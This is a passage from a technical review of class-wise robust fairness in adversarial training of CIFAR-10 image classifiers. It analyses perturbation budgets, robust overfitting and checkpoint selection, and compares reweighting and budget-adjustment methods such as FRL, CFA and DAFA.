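Average accuracy rose by 12.4 points, but accuracy on cats, already low, fell by about a third. The gap between ship and cat accuracy grew from 22 points to 55, and the odds of a correct answer on a ship went from about 4 times the odds on a cat to about 20 times. The drop for cats is roughly three times its standard error, even assuming each network was tested on a separate random sample of images. Ma and colleagues report no error bars across training runs, though cat accuracy fell at every step.

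They conclude that average robustness and fairness trade off against each other, because variance rose with the training budget for all three networks and all three attacks. They report the same trend for TRADES and for CIFAR-100. (One column for the wide network, FGSM at 20/255, is almost identical to its column for PGD at 16/255, which looks like a copying error. The calculations below use only the tests at 16/255.)

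### The theorem and its assumptions

Ma and colleagues also analyse the effect of the training budget $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ on two classes with normally distributed features, with positive means in one class and negative means in the other. The classes may differ in frequency, mean and spread. A linear classifier minimises average error under an attack of size $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ and is tested under an attack of size $\varepsilon_{\text{test}} \ge \varepsilon_{\text{train}}$. They prove that the variance of class-wise robust accuracy increases with $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ if the negative class has at least as much spread as the positive class.

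The formulas contain a constant $K$, which has to be positive. Its value is

$$K = d\,\log\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\sigma_-}{\sigma_+}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\alpha$ is the share of examples in the positive class, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are the standard deviations. If the classes have equal spread, $K$ is positive only when the positive class is more common.

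The equal-spread case therefore describes class imbalance, the same effect that Hu and colleagues analyse. It cannot explain results on CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size, although Ma and colleagues use it to explain why cats and deer lose accuracy. Unequal spread is the relevant case, because it makes $K$ positive even when classes are the same size.

When the classes have unequal spread, however, the theorem needs another condition. The example here is again the one-feature case from Xu and colleagues' model. The easy class has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the hard class has a mean of +2 and a standard deviation of 2, and both classes are equally common. The errors below are for a test attack of size 1.5.

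| Training budget | Easy class error (%) | Hard class error (%) | Average error (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.6 | 33.7 | 38.7 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 33.8 | 38.6 | 36.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 33.9 | 118 |
| 1.5 | 11.9 | 53.6 | 32.7 | 435 |

The easy class's error falls and the hard class's error rises at every step, as the proof establishes. But the variance falls before it rises, because the ordinary boundary is so close to the easy class that this class is at first less robust to a strong attack. The theorem holds only once the hard class is the less robust one. That is probably true of the CIFAR-10 networks, since cats and deer were already well below average at the smallest training budget.

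Hu and colleagues found errors in the proof of a companion theorem, which compares adversarial training with ordinary training for classes of equal spread. One inequality in the proof fails for small budgets. The theorem about increasing the training budget does not depend on it.

### Variance when accuracy is close to zero

Variance is a poor measure of fairness when a network gets almost everything wrong, because accuracies near zero cannot differ much. Under PGD at 16/255, ResNet18's average accuracy rose from 3.54% to 22.5% as the training budget grew, and the variance across classes rose from 10 to 128. The weakest network could not have reached a variance of 128, because even 35.4% accuracy on one class and zero on the other nine, the most unequal way to average 3.54%, gives a variance of only 113.

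Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023) report figures in *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* that show the same problem at the usual budget. Under FGSM, an ordinary ResNet-18 got 18.6% right on average and 9.0% on its worst class, compared with 56.7% and 26.7% after PGD training. The ordinary network is worse on both counts, yet their figures imply that its variance across classes is lower, at about 66 compared with 258. Under PGD, the ordinary network scored zero on every class, so its variance is zero, which is perfect equality by this measure.

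The difference between the best and worst class scores has the same weakness. Among the 17 CIFAR-10 models that Shah and colleagues scored, the model with the smallest difference has a worst-class score of 0.047, while the model with the largest difference has a worst-class score of 0.218.

An alternative is the normalised standard deviation, which Zhao and colleagues use to measure fairness and robustness together. It is the standard deviation of accuracy across classes divided by the average accuracy, so a lower value is better. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses it. Ma and colleagues' results at a test budget of 16/255 give the following values.

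| Network and attack | Trained at 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, FGSM | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| ResNet50, FGSM | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Wide network, FGSM | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| ResNet18, PGD | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| ResNet50, PGD | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Wide network, PGD | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Under PGD, all three networks have lower relative inequality at 16/255 than at 4/255, although their variance rises. Under FGSM, relative inequality rises steadily for ResNet50, hardly changes for the wide network, and falls and then rises partway back for ResNet18.

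The normalised measure is also biased, because dividing by a tiny average accuracy exaggerates small differences. Accuracies of 1% and 2% differ by only one point, but one is twice the other. Dividing by average error would be just as reasonable, since errors have the same standard deviation as accuracies. For ResNet18 under PGD, the measure based on error rises from 0.03 to 0.15.

Ma and colleagues' results therefore support a narrower conclusion than a general trade-off between robustness and fairness. Larger training budgets widened the absolute differences between classes. For ResNet50 under FGSM, relative differences also widened, and two hard classes lost accuracy. Under PGD, much of the increase in variance may reflect the higher average, and we cannot tell whether any class lost robustness without the accuracy of each class.

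### A sweep tested at 8/255

Wei and colleagues trained eight networks on CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, and tested them with ten-step PGD at 8/255. They averaged each class's robust accuracy separately over epochs 101–120, when average robustness was near its peak, and epochs 181–200, at the end of training.

Near the peak, the easy classes became more robust as the training budget increased across the whole range. The hard classes, especially bird, cat and deer, became less robust once the budget exceeded 8/255. These changes roughly cancelled out, so training above 8/255 hardly improved the best average robust accuracy.

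Larger budgets made every class, including the hard ones, more robust at the end of training. Wei and colleagues attribute this to reduced robust overfitting. They argue that a larger budget doesn't make hard classes more robust at the peak, but reduces how much robustness they lose afterwards.

Combining the theoretical models can reproduce the pattern near the peak. In the one-feature example with 48 weak features added, training at a budget of 1 removes the weak features, which lowers the hard class's error under an attack of size 1 from 75% to 35.2%. Raising the training budget to 1.5 only moves the boundary further towards the hard class, because there are no weak features left to remove. The hard class's error rises to 43.7%, the easy class's error falls from 10.8% to 4.6%, and the average rises from 23.0% to 24.2%.

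Wei and colleagues' feature model describes the gain from relying less on weak features, and Xu and colleagues' model describes the loss from moving the boundary. A hard class can therefore gain from adversarial training up to some budget and lose beyond it. Both models assume unlimited data, which rules out overfitting, so they cannot explain the pattern at the end of training.

### Why the two sweeps differ

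In Wei and colleagues' sweep, half of the training budgets exceed the test budget. Training against perturbations larger than any in the test can make the hard classes less robust without raising the average. In Ma and colleagues' sweep, the training budget never exceeds the test budget, so each increase trains the network against perturbations that the test includes. Average accuracy therefore kept rising up to 16/255.

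That difference alone does not explain why cats lost accuracy in Ma and colleagues' sweep even between 4/255 and 8/255, but the choice of attack may. The ResNet50 trained at 4/255 had 28.9% accuracy under FGSM and 3.3% under PGD at the same test budget, so at least 88% of the images it classified correctly under FGSM were misclassified under PGD. For the network trained at 16/255, that share was at least 42%. FGSM therefore overestimated robustness far more for the network trained at 4/255.

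Much of that network's 12.0% accuracy on cats was probably not real robustness. If cats were also below average under PGD, their accuracy under that attack was at most 3.3%, so stronger training could have lowered it only slightly and could even have raised it. Class accuracies under PGD or AutoAttack at 16/255 would settle this, but Ma and colleagues published only averages and variances for the stronger attacks.

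The checkpoint matters too, though it cannot explain the conflict by itself. Ma and colleagues trained for 120 epochs and lowered the learning rate at epochs 60 and 80, but they do not say which epoch their tables come from. If it was the last, Wei and colleagues' results from late in training suggest that cats should have gained accuracy from a larger budget, but under FGSM they lost it.

### Raising β in TRADES

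A larger $\beta$ also makes TRADES stronger, without a larger perturbation budget. When Wei and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 1 to 8, hard classes including bird, cat and deer lost much clean accuracy and gained little robustness, as in their budget sweep. These results are averages over epochs 151–170, when TRADES was near its best.

One likely reason is that the TRADES penalty doesn't use the correct label, so on a misclassified image it only reinforces the wrong prediction, which doesn't improve robust accuracy. Networks misclassify more clean images in hard classes, so less of the penalty's effect improves robust accuracy there.

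Xu and colleagues compared TRADES at two values of $\beta$ in an experiment where clean errors were about half those in their main CIFAR-10 results.

| Error (%) | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 6$ | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clean | 8.0 | 10.6 | +2.6 |
| Worst-class clean | 19.6 | 23.1 | +3.5 |
| Average robust | 48.1 | 42.7 | −5.4 |
| Worst-class robust | 73.3 | 70.6 | −2.7 |

Average robust error fell by about twice as much as average clean error rose, but worst-class robust error fell by less than worst-class clean error rose. The two worst-class rows may describe different classes, so they do not give the exact trade-off for any one class. Still, the larger $\beta$ reduced worst-class robust error only half as much as it reduced the average.

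## How the stopping point and overfitting affect the weakest class

Because of robust overfitting, researchers usually keep the checkpoint with the best average robust accuracy. That checkpoint can be a poor choice for the weakest class, whose accuracy changes much more from epoch to epoch than the average does.

### Swings between neighbouring checkpoints

Wei and colleagues tracked worst-class robust accuracy through a 200-epoch run of PGD training on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 101 and 120, when average robustness was near its peak, worst-class accuracy often changed by nearly 10 points from one checkpoint to the next, while the average changed by less than 1 point. The average was highest at epoch 108, when it reached 53.2% and worst-class accuracy was 23.5%. Two epochs later, the average had fallen to 52.6% and worst-class accuracy had risen to 28.1%.

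These swings barely show in the average because each class makes up only a tenth of it. Between epochs 108 and 110, the number of correct answers on the 10,000 test images fell by about 60. Every class had at least 28.1% accuracy at epoch 110, so the worst class at epoch 108 must have gained at least 46 correct answers. The other nine classes together lost at least 106, an average of about 1.2 points each. A small shift in the boundary between cats and other animals could produce these changes.

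Sampling error probably cannot explain the whole 4.6-point gain. The gain's standard error would be about 2 points if each checkpoint had been tested on a separate sample of 1,000 images, and it is probably smaller here because both were tested on the same images. Swings of nearly 10 points are too large to be noise in the test sample, but the 0.6-point loss in the average could be noise.

However, Wei and colleagues picked these two epochs after seeing the results, so the advantage of epoch 110 would probably be smaller on new images. Choosing a checkpoint fairly requires held-out images, which are scarce. One of their methods averages the network's weights only over checkpoints with high enough accuracy on the worst class, measured on 100 held-out images per class. At 25% accuracy, the standard error of that measurement is 4.3 points, almost as large as the difference between epochs 108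 and 110. Holding out 500 images per class would reduce it to 1.9 points but use a tenth of the training data.

The choice of checkpoint may also explain a disagreement between two papers that used the same small network, PreAct-ResNet18, and the same learning-rate schedule. For PGD training, Wei and colleagues report an average accuracy of 46.7% under AutoAttack and 20.1% on the worst class, at the checkpoint where the sum of the two was highest. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports 47.4% and 12.9%. The worst-class figures differ by 7.2 points, although the standard deviation across Wei and colleagues' five runs was only 1.3. Both papers report a worst-class accuracy of 24.4% for the remedy that Wei and colleagues propose, so its improvement over PGD training is 4.3 points in the first paper and 11.5 in the second.

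### The gap at the best and last checkpoints

Wei and colleagues also compared the best and last checkpoints under AutoAttack. These are averages over five runs.

| Training | Checkpoint | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) | Average minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Best | 46.7 | 20.1 | 26.6 |
| PGD | Last | 43.0 | 15.5 | 27.5 |
| TRADES | Best | 48.3 | 21.7 | 26.6 |
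| TRADES | Last | 46.9 | 18.5 | 28.4 |

Overfitting hurts the worst class more than the average, especially in relative terms. With PGD training, the worst class lost 23% of its robust accuracy and the average lost 8%. But more than 90% of the final gap between them already existed at the best checkpoint. The increase after that checkpoint may be an overestimate, because Wei and colleagues chose the checkpoint partly for its high worst-class accuracy.

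The gap between classes can also shrink while overfitting stays much the same. In *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, a penalty on the confusion matrix raised worst-class accuracy from 20.7% with TRADES to 33.8%. The learning curves showed similar robust overfitting, and the difference between average training and test accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 6.1 to 5.5 points.

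### When training and test data disagree about the weakest class

The weakest class is not always the same one. Cat was 11 points below the next class in Tian and colleagues' network, but the bottom two can be much closer. In *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class*, Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher (2023) report that standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 gave 23.5% robust accuracy on the worst class and an average of 24.0% on the worst two. The second-worst class therefore had 24.5%, so a different sample of test images could easily have reversed the order.

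The order of the classes can also differ between training and test images. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* measured class accuracies under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained wide residual network, and the worst class on CIFAR-10's training images was not the worst on its test images. Methods that give more weight to classes with low training accuracy can therefore prioritize the wrong class. For example, if deer had 50% robust accuracy in training and 33% in testing, while cats had 52% and 25%, such a method would give deer more weight than cats, although cats do worse on new images.

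The paper uses two measures of agreement between training accuracies $a_c$ and test accuracies $b_c$. The first is their covariance,

$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(a_c-\bar a)(b_c-\bar b),$$

which is large when the same classes are far above or below average in both sets. The second, Kendall's rank correlation, uses only the order of the classes. Ten classes form 45 pairs. If $P$ pairs have the same order in both sets and $Q$ have opposite orders, the correlation is $(P-Q)/45$. Reversing only the two weakest classes gives $(44-1)/45$, or 0.96, so the worst class can change even when the two rankings agree almost perfectly.

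Training and test results agreed less after fine-tuning with either of two reweighting methods, FRL and FAAL, than after ordinary adversarial training. The researchers conclude that reweighting can worsen the mismatch and limit its own benefit. But some loss of agreement would occur even if reweighting worked as intended. If it halved every class's distance from the average in both sets, the covariance between training and test results would fall to a quarter of its value. Kendall's correlation depends only on the classes' order, but sampling noise reverses more pairs when the classes are closer together. Despite the mismatch, both methods raised the worst-class test accuracy of a TRADES network by 11 to 12 points in the same paper.

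Robust overfitting should make training accuracy a worse guide to the weakest class. As a network memorises its training images, its accuracy on those images approaches 100% for all ten classes, but its accuracy on new images can still differ widely between classes.

### Features that classes share

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that an overfitting network discards cross-class features, which several classes share, such as the wheels on both automobiles and trucks. A class-specific feature belongs to only one class.

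Their measure uses the network's last layer, which computes the logit of class $i$ as $\sum_j W_{ij}\,g_j(x)$, where $g_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$ in image $x$. The separate terms of this sum form a list, called an attribution vector, that records how much each feature contributes to the logit. Averaging these vectors over the attacked test images of class $i$ gives $A_i$. The class attribution similarity (CAS) adds up the positive cosine similarities between classes:

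$$\text{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max\big(\cos(A_i,A_j),\,0\big).$$

For example, suppose wheels, a car roof and a cargo box contribute $(2,1,0)$ to the automobile logit and $(2,0,1)$ to the truck logit. The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.8. If the network starts to rely less on wheels and the vectors change to $(1,2,0)$ and $(1,0,2)$, the similarity falls to 0.2. Ten classes have 90 ordered pairs, so CAS can be at most 90.

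Wei, Guo and Wang trained networks on CIFAR-10 with three perturbation budgets. Robust accuracy fell as the budget grew, apparently because they tested each network with the same budget they used to train it.

| Budget | CAS at epoch 10 | CAS at best checkpoint | CAS at last checkpoint | Robust accuracy at epoch 10 (%) | Best robust accuracy (%) | Last robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
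| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

CAS rose until the best checkpoint and then fell well below its early value. It also clearly dropped from the best checkpoint to the last on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with ℓ2 attacks, and in a small vision transformer. At a perturbation budget of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the similarities hardly changed.

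They attribute the drop to the training labels. Early in training, wheels help the network distinguish an automobile from an animal, which lowers the loss. Later, much of the remaining loss on automobile images comes from the probability the network gives to "truck". Wheels raise that probability, so the network can lower the loss further by relying on them less. It then has fewer features left for recognizing an automobile when an attack disguises the ones specific to that class.

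The figures fit this account, but CAS alone does not determine robustness. At 8/255, the last checkpoint has a much lower CAS than epoch 10, yet its robust accuracy is 5.6 points higher. Memorisation and many other changes also happen late in training, and no experiment isolates the effect of losing shared features.

Their mathematical model does not settle the question either. It has three classes, each with one feature of its own and one shared with each of the other two. Features that are present have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier gives weight $w_1$ to class-specific features and $w_2$ to shared ones. Under an attack of size $\varepsilon$, the correct class leads its stronger rival by an average of

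$$w_1(\mu-2\varepsilon)+w_2\left(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}-2\varepsilon\right).$$

The term $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$ appears because the stronger rival is the one that benefits from the noise in the shared features. Training therefore sets $w_2$ to zero once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\tfrac12(\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi)$, but keeps the class-specific features until $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\tfrac12\mu$.

According to another theorem in the paper, raising $w_2$, up to the value of $w_1$, makes the correct class more likely to beat a given rival under attack. But the prediction is correct only if that class beats both rivals. With $\mu=\sigma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, training drops the shared features, and the robust accuracy is 69.1%. Setting $w_2$ equal to $w_1$ raises the chance of beating one particular rival to 76.0% but lowers the robust accuracy to 63.4%, so dropping the shared features is the right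 choice in this example.

The same account could also explain why soft labels, which spread some probability over several classes, reduce robust overfitting. Suppose the network gives an automobile image a 12% probability of being a truck. An ordinary label sets the target for "truck" at 0%, so training lowers the truck logit and makes the network rely less on wheels. In distillation, a teacher network might also give "truck" 12%, in which case training no longer pushes the logit down. Wei, Guo and Wang found that the attribution similarities hardly changed between the best and last checkpoints of a distilled network. However, soft labels also reduce the pressure on a network to memorise ambiguous images, so the result does not distinguish between the two explanations.

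The paper doesn't report accuracy for each class, so it is only indirectly relevant to the weakest one. If a network loses the features that animals share as it overfits, it should misclassify cats as vehicles more often at the last checkpoint than at the best one. Comparing the two checkpoints' confusion matrices would test this.

### Memorised images and hard classes

Memorisation links overfitting to the class gap more directly, because the images that networks memorise come disproportionately from hard classes. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* scores an image's difficulty by how often the network misclassifies the unperturbed version during training, typically over the first 90 epochs. It selects the hardest images regardless of class, whereas Liu and colleagues took equal numbers from each class.

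Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images reached up to 100% when PGD training included them, but was 0% when it left them out. The 5,000 easiest images kept substantial robust accuracy even when the network had not trained on them. Part of this contrast comes from how the images were selected, since the hardest images are those the network kept getting wrong even without an attack.

Robust accuracy was 46.1% at the end of ordinary PGD training. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels lowered it only to 45.7%, while removing the images raised it to 48.8%. The correct labels of these images therefore added almost nothing to robustness, although they helped clean accuracy, which fell from 86.8% to 82.3% with random labels.

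Larger perturbation budgets make hard images much harder to learn from. The researchers trained networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images.

| Training | Clean accuracy, easiest images (%) | Clean accuracy, hardest images (%) | Robust accuracy, easiest images (%) | Robust accuracy, hardest images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.5 | 77.6 | – | – |
| PGD, 2/255 | 75.7 | 45.5 | 62.0 | 22.5 |
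| PGD, 4/255 | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.5 | 9.0 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 61.6 | 19.9 | 39.6 | 8.7 |

The two sets are almost equally useful for ordinary training. With perturbations of up to 8/255, adversarial training on the hardest images gives a robust accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. The unequal numbers of images per class probably contribute to this low accuracy, but they did little harm in ordinary training.

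A simple linear classifier illustrates why the attack affects hard images more. The size of the loss gradient with respect to an image's logit is $1/(1+e^{d})$, where $d$ is the image's distance on the correct side of the boundary. An attack of size 1 raises the gradient from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard image at distance 1, but only from 0.007 to 0.018 for an easy image at distance 5. Hard images therefore have more influence on the weights under attack. On the full training set, robust accuracy on hard images rose after the learning rate dropped, while test accuracy fell. Both changes were larger at larger attack budgets. The researchers interpret this as the network memorising more of the hard images.

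Their remedy, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), softens the labels of hard images. For an image with difficulty $s$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the target probability for the correct class is

$$1-(1-\lambda)s,$$

and the other classes share the rest equally. With $\lambda=0.5$, the easiest image keeps its ordinary label. The hardest has a target of 50% for its own class and 5.6% for each of the other nine. The average target for the correct class is about 90%. Smoothing every label to 90% raised the robust accuracy of PGD training from 51.8% to only 52.0%, while DPLS raised it to 54.0% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

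The researchers also report robust accuracy for five hard classes (bird, cat, deer, dog and frog) and for the five remaining easy classes. They measure it with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong test similar in purpose to AutoAttack. For TRADES, the figures for easy classes can be calculated from the overall averages.

| Training | Easy classes (%) | Hard classes (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
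| PGD | 67.6 | 36.0 | 31.6 |
| PGD with DPLS | 68.7 | 39.4 | 29.2 |
| TRADES | 68.6 | 39.5 | 29.1 |
| TRADES with DPLS | 70.2 | 40.2 | 30.1 |

With PGD training, the hard classes gained 3.5 points and the easy classes 1.0, so reducing memorisation closed a small part of the gap. With TRADES, the easy classes gained more, and the hard classes' gain of 0.6 points could be noise. Even the PGD result leaves a gap of 29 points. It also groups five classes together, so it does not show how much the worst class improved.

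Removing hard images instead of softening their labels could hurt weak classes. With TRADES, training on the full set gave 54.1% robust accuracy. Dropping the hardest tenth of the images gave 54.6%, and dropping the hardest 500 from each class gave 54.2%. The first method removes more images from the hard classes, so it could lower robust accuracy on cats even though its average is slightly higher.

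### The gap with generated training data

Training on large sets of generated images almost eliminates robust overfitting, which makes it useful for testing how much of the class gap depends on that overfitting. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* reports per-class results under AutoAttack for two networks that Pang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a million generated images. The TRADES network in the first row used no generated images.

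| Network | Generated images | Average robust accuracy (%) | Worst-class robust accuracy (%) | Average minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 52.5 | 23.2 | 29.3 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 61.0 | 33.8 | 27.2 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 1 million | 63.3 | 35.1 | 28.2 |

The networks trained with generated images are 11 to 12 points more accurate on their worst class, but the gap is only one or two points smaller. The networks also differ in architecture and training loss, so training the same network with and without generated images would better measure how much the extra data helps each class. Still, a gap of 27 points when overfitting nearly disappears is strong evidence that overfitting is not its main cause.

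On harder datasets, training with generated images can leave some classes with no measured robustness. A network trained on Tiny ImageNet with 50 million generated images had an average robust accuracy of 31.3%, but 0% on its worst class. Each class has only 50 test images, so the worst class's true robust accuracy may be a few percent.

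## Corrections: reweighting classes and changing their perturbation budgets

PGD training minimises the average loss over classes and gives every class the same perturbation budget. Researchers then usually keep the checkpoint with the best average robust accuracy. Each of these choices can hurt the weakest class. Most proposed corrections give hard classes more weight in the training loss. Others change each class's perturbation budget, the labels, or how checkpoints are combined.

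### Class weights

Benz and colleagues borrowed a simple method from work on unbalanced datasets, where rare classes often get extra weight. Each class's loss has a weight that starts at 1. After every epoch, the weight rises by 0.05 if the class's accuracy is at or below the average and falls by 0.05 if it is above. A class one point below average gets the same increase as one 30 points below. A class that stayed above average for the first 20 epochs would have a weight of zero.

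On CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy on cats by about 7 points but lowered the average from 48.8% to 40.2%, so the other nine classes lost an average of about 10 points each. Clean accuracy fell less, from 78.9% to 75%, and the worst class went from about 30 points below the clean average to about 10 below.

Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, tested the same kind of weighting on ResNet-18 and found a similar trade-off. Under AutoAttack, the weighted network's accuracy was 40.3% on average and 29.2% on the worst class, compared with 48.6% and 21.7% for TRADES. Of the five networks they compared, the weighted one had by far the lowest variance across classes but also the lowest average accuracy.

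Smaller changes in weight can reduce average accuracy much less. Li and Liu trained TRADES networks with a fixed weight for cat and divided the rest equally among the other classes. Raising cat's weight from 0.05 to 0.15 (equal weighting would give 0.10) greatly improved worst-class robust accuracy and hardly changed the average. Raising it to 0.25 lowered both, probably because another class had become the worst. The best weight is hard to guess in advance, so most later methods adjust the weights during training.

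### FRL: larger budgets when a class falls behind

Xu and colleagues' method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), starts from a network that is already robust and sets limits on how far any class may fall behind:

$$R_{\text{nat},i}-R_{\text{nat}}\le\tau_1,\qquad R_{\text{bdy},i}-R_{\text{bdy}}\le\tau_2.$$

$R_{\text{nat},i}$ and $R_{\text{bdy},i}$ are the clean and boundary errors of class $i$, and the terms without $i$ are averages over all classes. Xu and colleagues set both limits to 5 or 7 points and measured the errors on 300 held-out images per class. Each limit has a multiplier $\phi$ that acts as an extra weight on that error in the training loss. For clean error, the update is

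$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i+\alpha\,(R_{\text{nat},i}-R_{\text{nat}}-\tau_1),$$

and $\phi_i$ cannot fall below zero. The multiplier for boundary error works the same way.

Extra weight turned out to be a poor way to reduce boundary error. When Xu and colleagues gave more weight to the boundary error of deer, that error fell, but deer's clean error rose. Enlarging the perturbation budget for deer lowered its boundary error without raising its clean error. FRL can therefore also change the budget:

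$$\varepsilon_i\leftarrow\varepsilon_i\exp\big(\alpha\,(R_{\text{bdy},i}-R_{\text{bdy}}-\tau_2)\big),$$

with a maximum of 16/255. (The formula as printed leaves out the average, $R_{\text{bdy}}$, although the paper's algorithm subtracts it when updating the weights. Without that term, even automobile's budget would grow.)

These are the results on CIFAR-10 with limits of 5 points, converted from errors to accuracies. The attack is PGD at 8/255.

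| Training | Average clean (%) | Worst-class clean (%) | Average robust (%) | Worst-class robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.5 | 66.2 | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| TRADES, $\beta=6$ | 80.4 | 60.9 | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| FRL, weights only | 84.0 | 77.5 | 42.4 | 26.7 |
| FRL, budgets only | 83.1 | 75.1 | 48.1 | 24.5 |
| FRL, both | 83.0 | 73.2 | 47.3 | 30.5 |

FRL uses the TRADES penalty, so TRADES is a fairer comparison than PGD training. Against TRADES with $\beta=6$, the full method gains 8.1 points of robust accuracy on the worst class and loses 3.4 points on average. Compared with PGD training, it seems to improve both robust accuracies but lowers clean accuracy by 1.5 points.

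### CFA: smaller budgets for hard classes

Wei and colleagues do the opposite in CFA (class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training). They set the budget of class $k$ after each epoch to

$$\varepsilon_k=(\lambda+t_k)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $t_k$ is the class's robust accuracy on the training images in that epoch, $\varepsilon$ is the usual 8/255, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 for PGD training and 0.3 for TRADES. A class with 50% training accuracy keeps the usual budget when $\lambda=0.5$. Harder classes get less and easier ones more. The rule corrects itself to some extent, because a class with too small a budget becomes easy to fit, which raises $t_k$ and enlarges the budget again.

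With TRADES, CFA also adjusts the penalty weight $\beta$ for each class by the same kind of formula and divides each image's loss by $1+\beta_k$. Suppose $t_k$ is 0.35 for cat and 0.75 for automobile. With a constant of 0.5 and the usual $\beta$ of 6, $\beta_k$ is 5.1 for cat and 7.5 for automobile. The clean loss then has a weight of 0.16 for cats and 0.12 for automobiles, so training puts more emphasis on classifying clean cat images correctly.

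The last part of CFA deals with the swings in worst-class accuracy between checkpoints. Like ordinary weight averaging, it keeps a running average of the network's weights, with each new checkpoint contributing 15%, but it skips any checkpoint whose worst class has less than 20% robust accuracy on the held-out images. With only 100 such images per class, a checkpoint with a true worst-class accuracy of 24% would be skipped about one time in seven.

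Wei and colleagues tested the parts separately with PGD training and AutoAttack.

| Addition to PGD training | Average robust (%) | Worst-class robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 20.1 |
| Class budgets | 47.6 | 22.8 |
| Ordinary weight averaging | 49.6 | 21.3 |
| Averaging without the rejected checkpoints | 49.3 | 23.1 |
| Full CFA | 50.1 | 24.4 |

Most of CFA's gain in average accuracy comes from ordinary weight averaging, which does not depend on class. The class-specific perturbation budgets and the checkpoint test contribute more to the worst class's accuracy.

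### DAFA: taking from similar classes

FRL and CFA both adjust a class's treatment according to its own accuracy. DAFA (distance-aware fair adversarial training) also takes into account which classes resemble it, because Lee and colleagues attribute a class's difficulty mainly to its neighbours. It makes sense to improve a class by lowering the accuracy of a neighbour, since a distant class would lose more for the same gain. Suppose, for example, that three classes have means of −4, 0 and 2 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. Moving the boundary between the middle and right-hand classes can raise the middle class's accuracy by 2 points while lowering the right-hand class's by 2.2 points. Moving the boundary with the left-hand class to get the same 2 points would lower that class's accuracy by 8.8 points, because few examples of the middle class lie near that boundary.

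Lee and colleagues train normally for 70 epochs and record $p_i(j)$, the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ on attacked images of class $i$. They then compare every pair of classes. If $i$ is the harder one, meaning $p_i(i)<p_j(j)$, they move an amount $\lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)$ from the weight of $j$ to the weight of $i$. All weights start at 1, and each transfer leaves their sum unchanged. Images of class $y$ then have the loss

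$$W_y L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le W_y\varepsilon}\text{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x+\delta)\big),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The weight $W_y$ therefore changes both the clean loss and the budget. DAFA computes it only once, so the method adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

Suppose the network gives attacked cats an average probability of 0.30 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.02 for automobile. It gives attacked dogs 0.40 for dog and attacked automobiles 0.70 for automobile. With $\lambda=1$, a weight of $0.25\times0.40=0.10$ moves from dog to cat, and $0.02\times0.70=0.014$ moves from automobile to cat. If we count only these two transfers, the weights become 1.114 for cat, 0.90 for dog and 0.986 for automobile.

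The next table shows one budget update under each rule, starting from 8/255. The FRL row uses the errors of Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained network, with $\tau_2=5\%$ and $\alpha=0.05$. The CFA row uses the same network's robust test accuracies (17.3% for cat, 33.6% for dog and 65.7% for automobile) instead of training accuracies, which would normally be higher.

| Rule | Cat budget (out of 255) | Dog budget | Automobile budget |
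|---|---|---|---|
| FRL | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| CFA | 5.4 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| DAFA | 8.9 | 7.2 | 7.9 |

FRL repeats its small update many times. Much of cat's robust error is clean error, so its boundary error is only 7 points above average, and FRL helps it mainly through the weight on its clean loss. DAFA takes more weight from dog than from any other class, although dog is also a hard class.

### Why opposite budget rules can both help

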